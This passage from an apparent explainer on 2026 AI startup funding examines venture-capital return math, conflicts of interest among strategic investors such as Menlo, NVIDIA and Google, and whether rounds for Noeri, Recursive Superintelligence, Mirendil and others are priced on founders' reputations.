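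A venture firm expects most of its investments to do badly. If it puts $50 million into each of 20 startups, and 19 lose everything but one returns 60 times the investment, the firm has turned $1 billion into $3 billion. It can therefore make sense to back a company that will probably fail, if the possible return is large enough. Menlo's decision to lead the round is evidence that it sees a large possible market, but weaker evidence that it expects Noeri to win that market.

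Menlo also has something to lose if Noeri succeeds, because it has backed Anthropic (Menlo Ventures, 2025, which doesn't give the size of the stake). A customer that switches from Claude to a Noeri system will pay Anthropic less. Noeri's lead investor may therefore not always want what is best for Noeri, for example if Anthropic offered to buy Noeri.

The strategic investors can profit even if their shares in Noeri never pay off, because customers that run their own AI would need more NVIDIA chips and Cisco network equipment. Snowflake charges customers largely for the computing they use on their stored data, so an improvement loop that keeps reading a company's records would raise that company's bill.

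Besides Noeri, NVIDIA has invested in Recursive Superintelligence, Mirendil and River AI. IT Juzi found that of nine AI companies that reached a $1 billion valuation within six months of their founding in 2026, NVIDIA had backed four and its rival AMD three. Nearly all of these companies need a great deal of computing. NVIDIA's name on Noeri's home page helps introduce it to customers, but NVIDIA hasn't singled out Noeri as the likely winner.

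Similarly, Google invested in Mirendil's November round and also sells the startup computing power, so some of its investment may come back as payments to Google Cloud. Such deals can be sensible, but a round that includes them is a less reliable measure of what an investor with nothing to sell would pay.

### Are investors paying for reputations?

Almost none of the nine young companies in IT Juzi's article had revenue, most had no product, and only one, a Chinese maker of robot hands, was making a profit. With no accounts to examine, IT Juzi argues, investors could price only the founders' careers, which is also why some of these rounds took just a month or two. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), on the hedge fund site HedgeCo, likewise describes Discovery Loop's round as "priced on the pedigree" of its founders.

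When IT Juzi wrote about Recursive Superintelligence in September, the company had about 25 employees, no published model and a valuation of $186 million per employee. Xiaofanzhuo noted in October that it still had no results anyone could verify. Discovery Loop has raised $28 million for each of its 43 employees, and River AI about $55 million for each of its 20.

According to Xiaofanzhuo, investors reply that research is no longer just a cost that comes before the product. If AI can help create stronger AI, they argue, the research may be the product, and the few people who know how to do it are the asset. Some also cite four steps described by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng: models that reason, general agents, continual learning, and models that develop their successors. They think the industry is between the second and third steps, and that now is the cheapest time to buy a share in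 the fourth. Noeri's promise of AI that learns on the job belongs to the third step, continual learning.

If Recursive would be worth $100 billion on success and nothing otherwise, a 5% chance of success makes it worth $5 billion, slightly more than investors paid. At a 2% chance, it would be worth $2 billion, and they would have paid more than twice its value. Nobody can tell from Socher's CV whether the chance is 2% or 5%. A famous founder does raise the odds by attracting good researchers and other investors, but those who set the price still had to guess the chance of success.

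A company's valuation can also respond to its results. Mirendil's reported valuation rose from $1 billion to $5 billion in less than five months, and it released its first model in that time. However, Xiaofanzhuo reported before the release that the company was already discussing a $5 billion valuation, so outside investors may have learned little from the model that the price didn't already reflect.

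Reputation surely helped Noeri too. When it announced the round, it had published no test results, and its most visible asset was two well-known professors. But it raised only about $6 million for each of the 19 people on its launch team, and its product is easier to judge than Recursive's. A customer can find out within weeks whether an invoice agent makes fewer expensive mistakes, while Recursive's investors may wait years to learn whether AI can take over AI research. The smaller round also leaves Noeri less time. If it spends the money over two years, it will need paying customers or new investors by late 2028.
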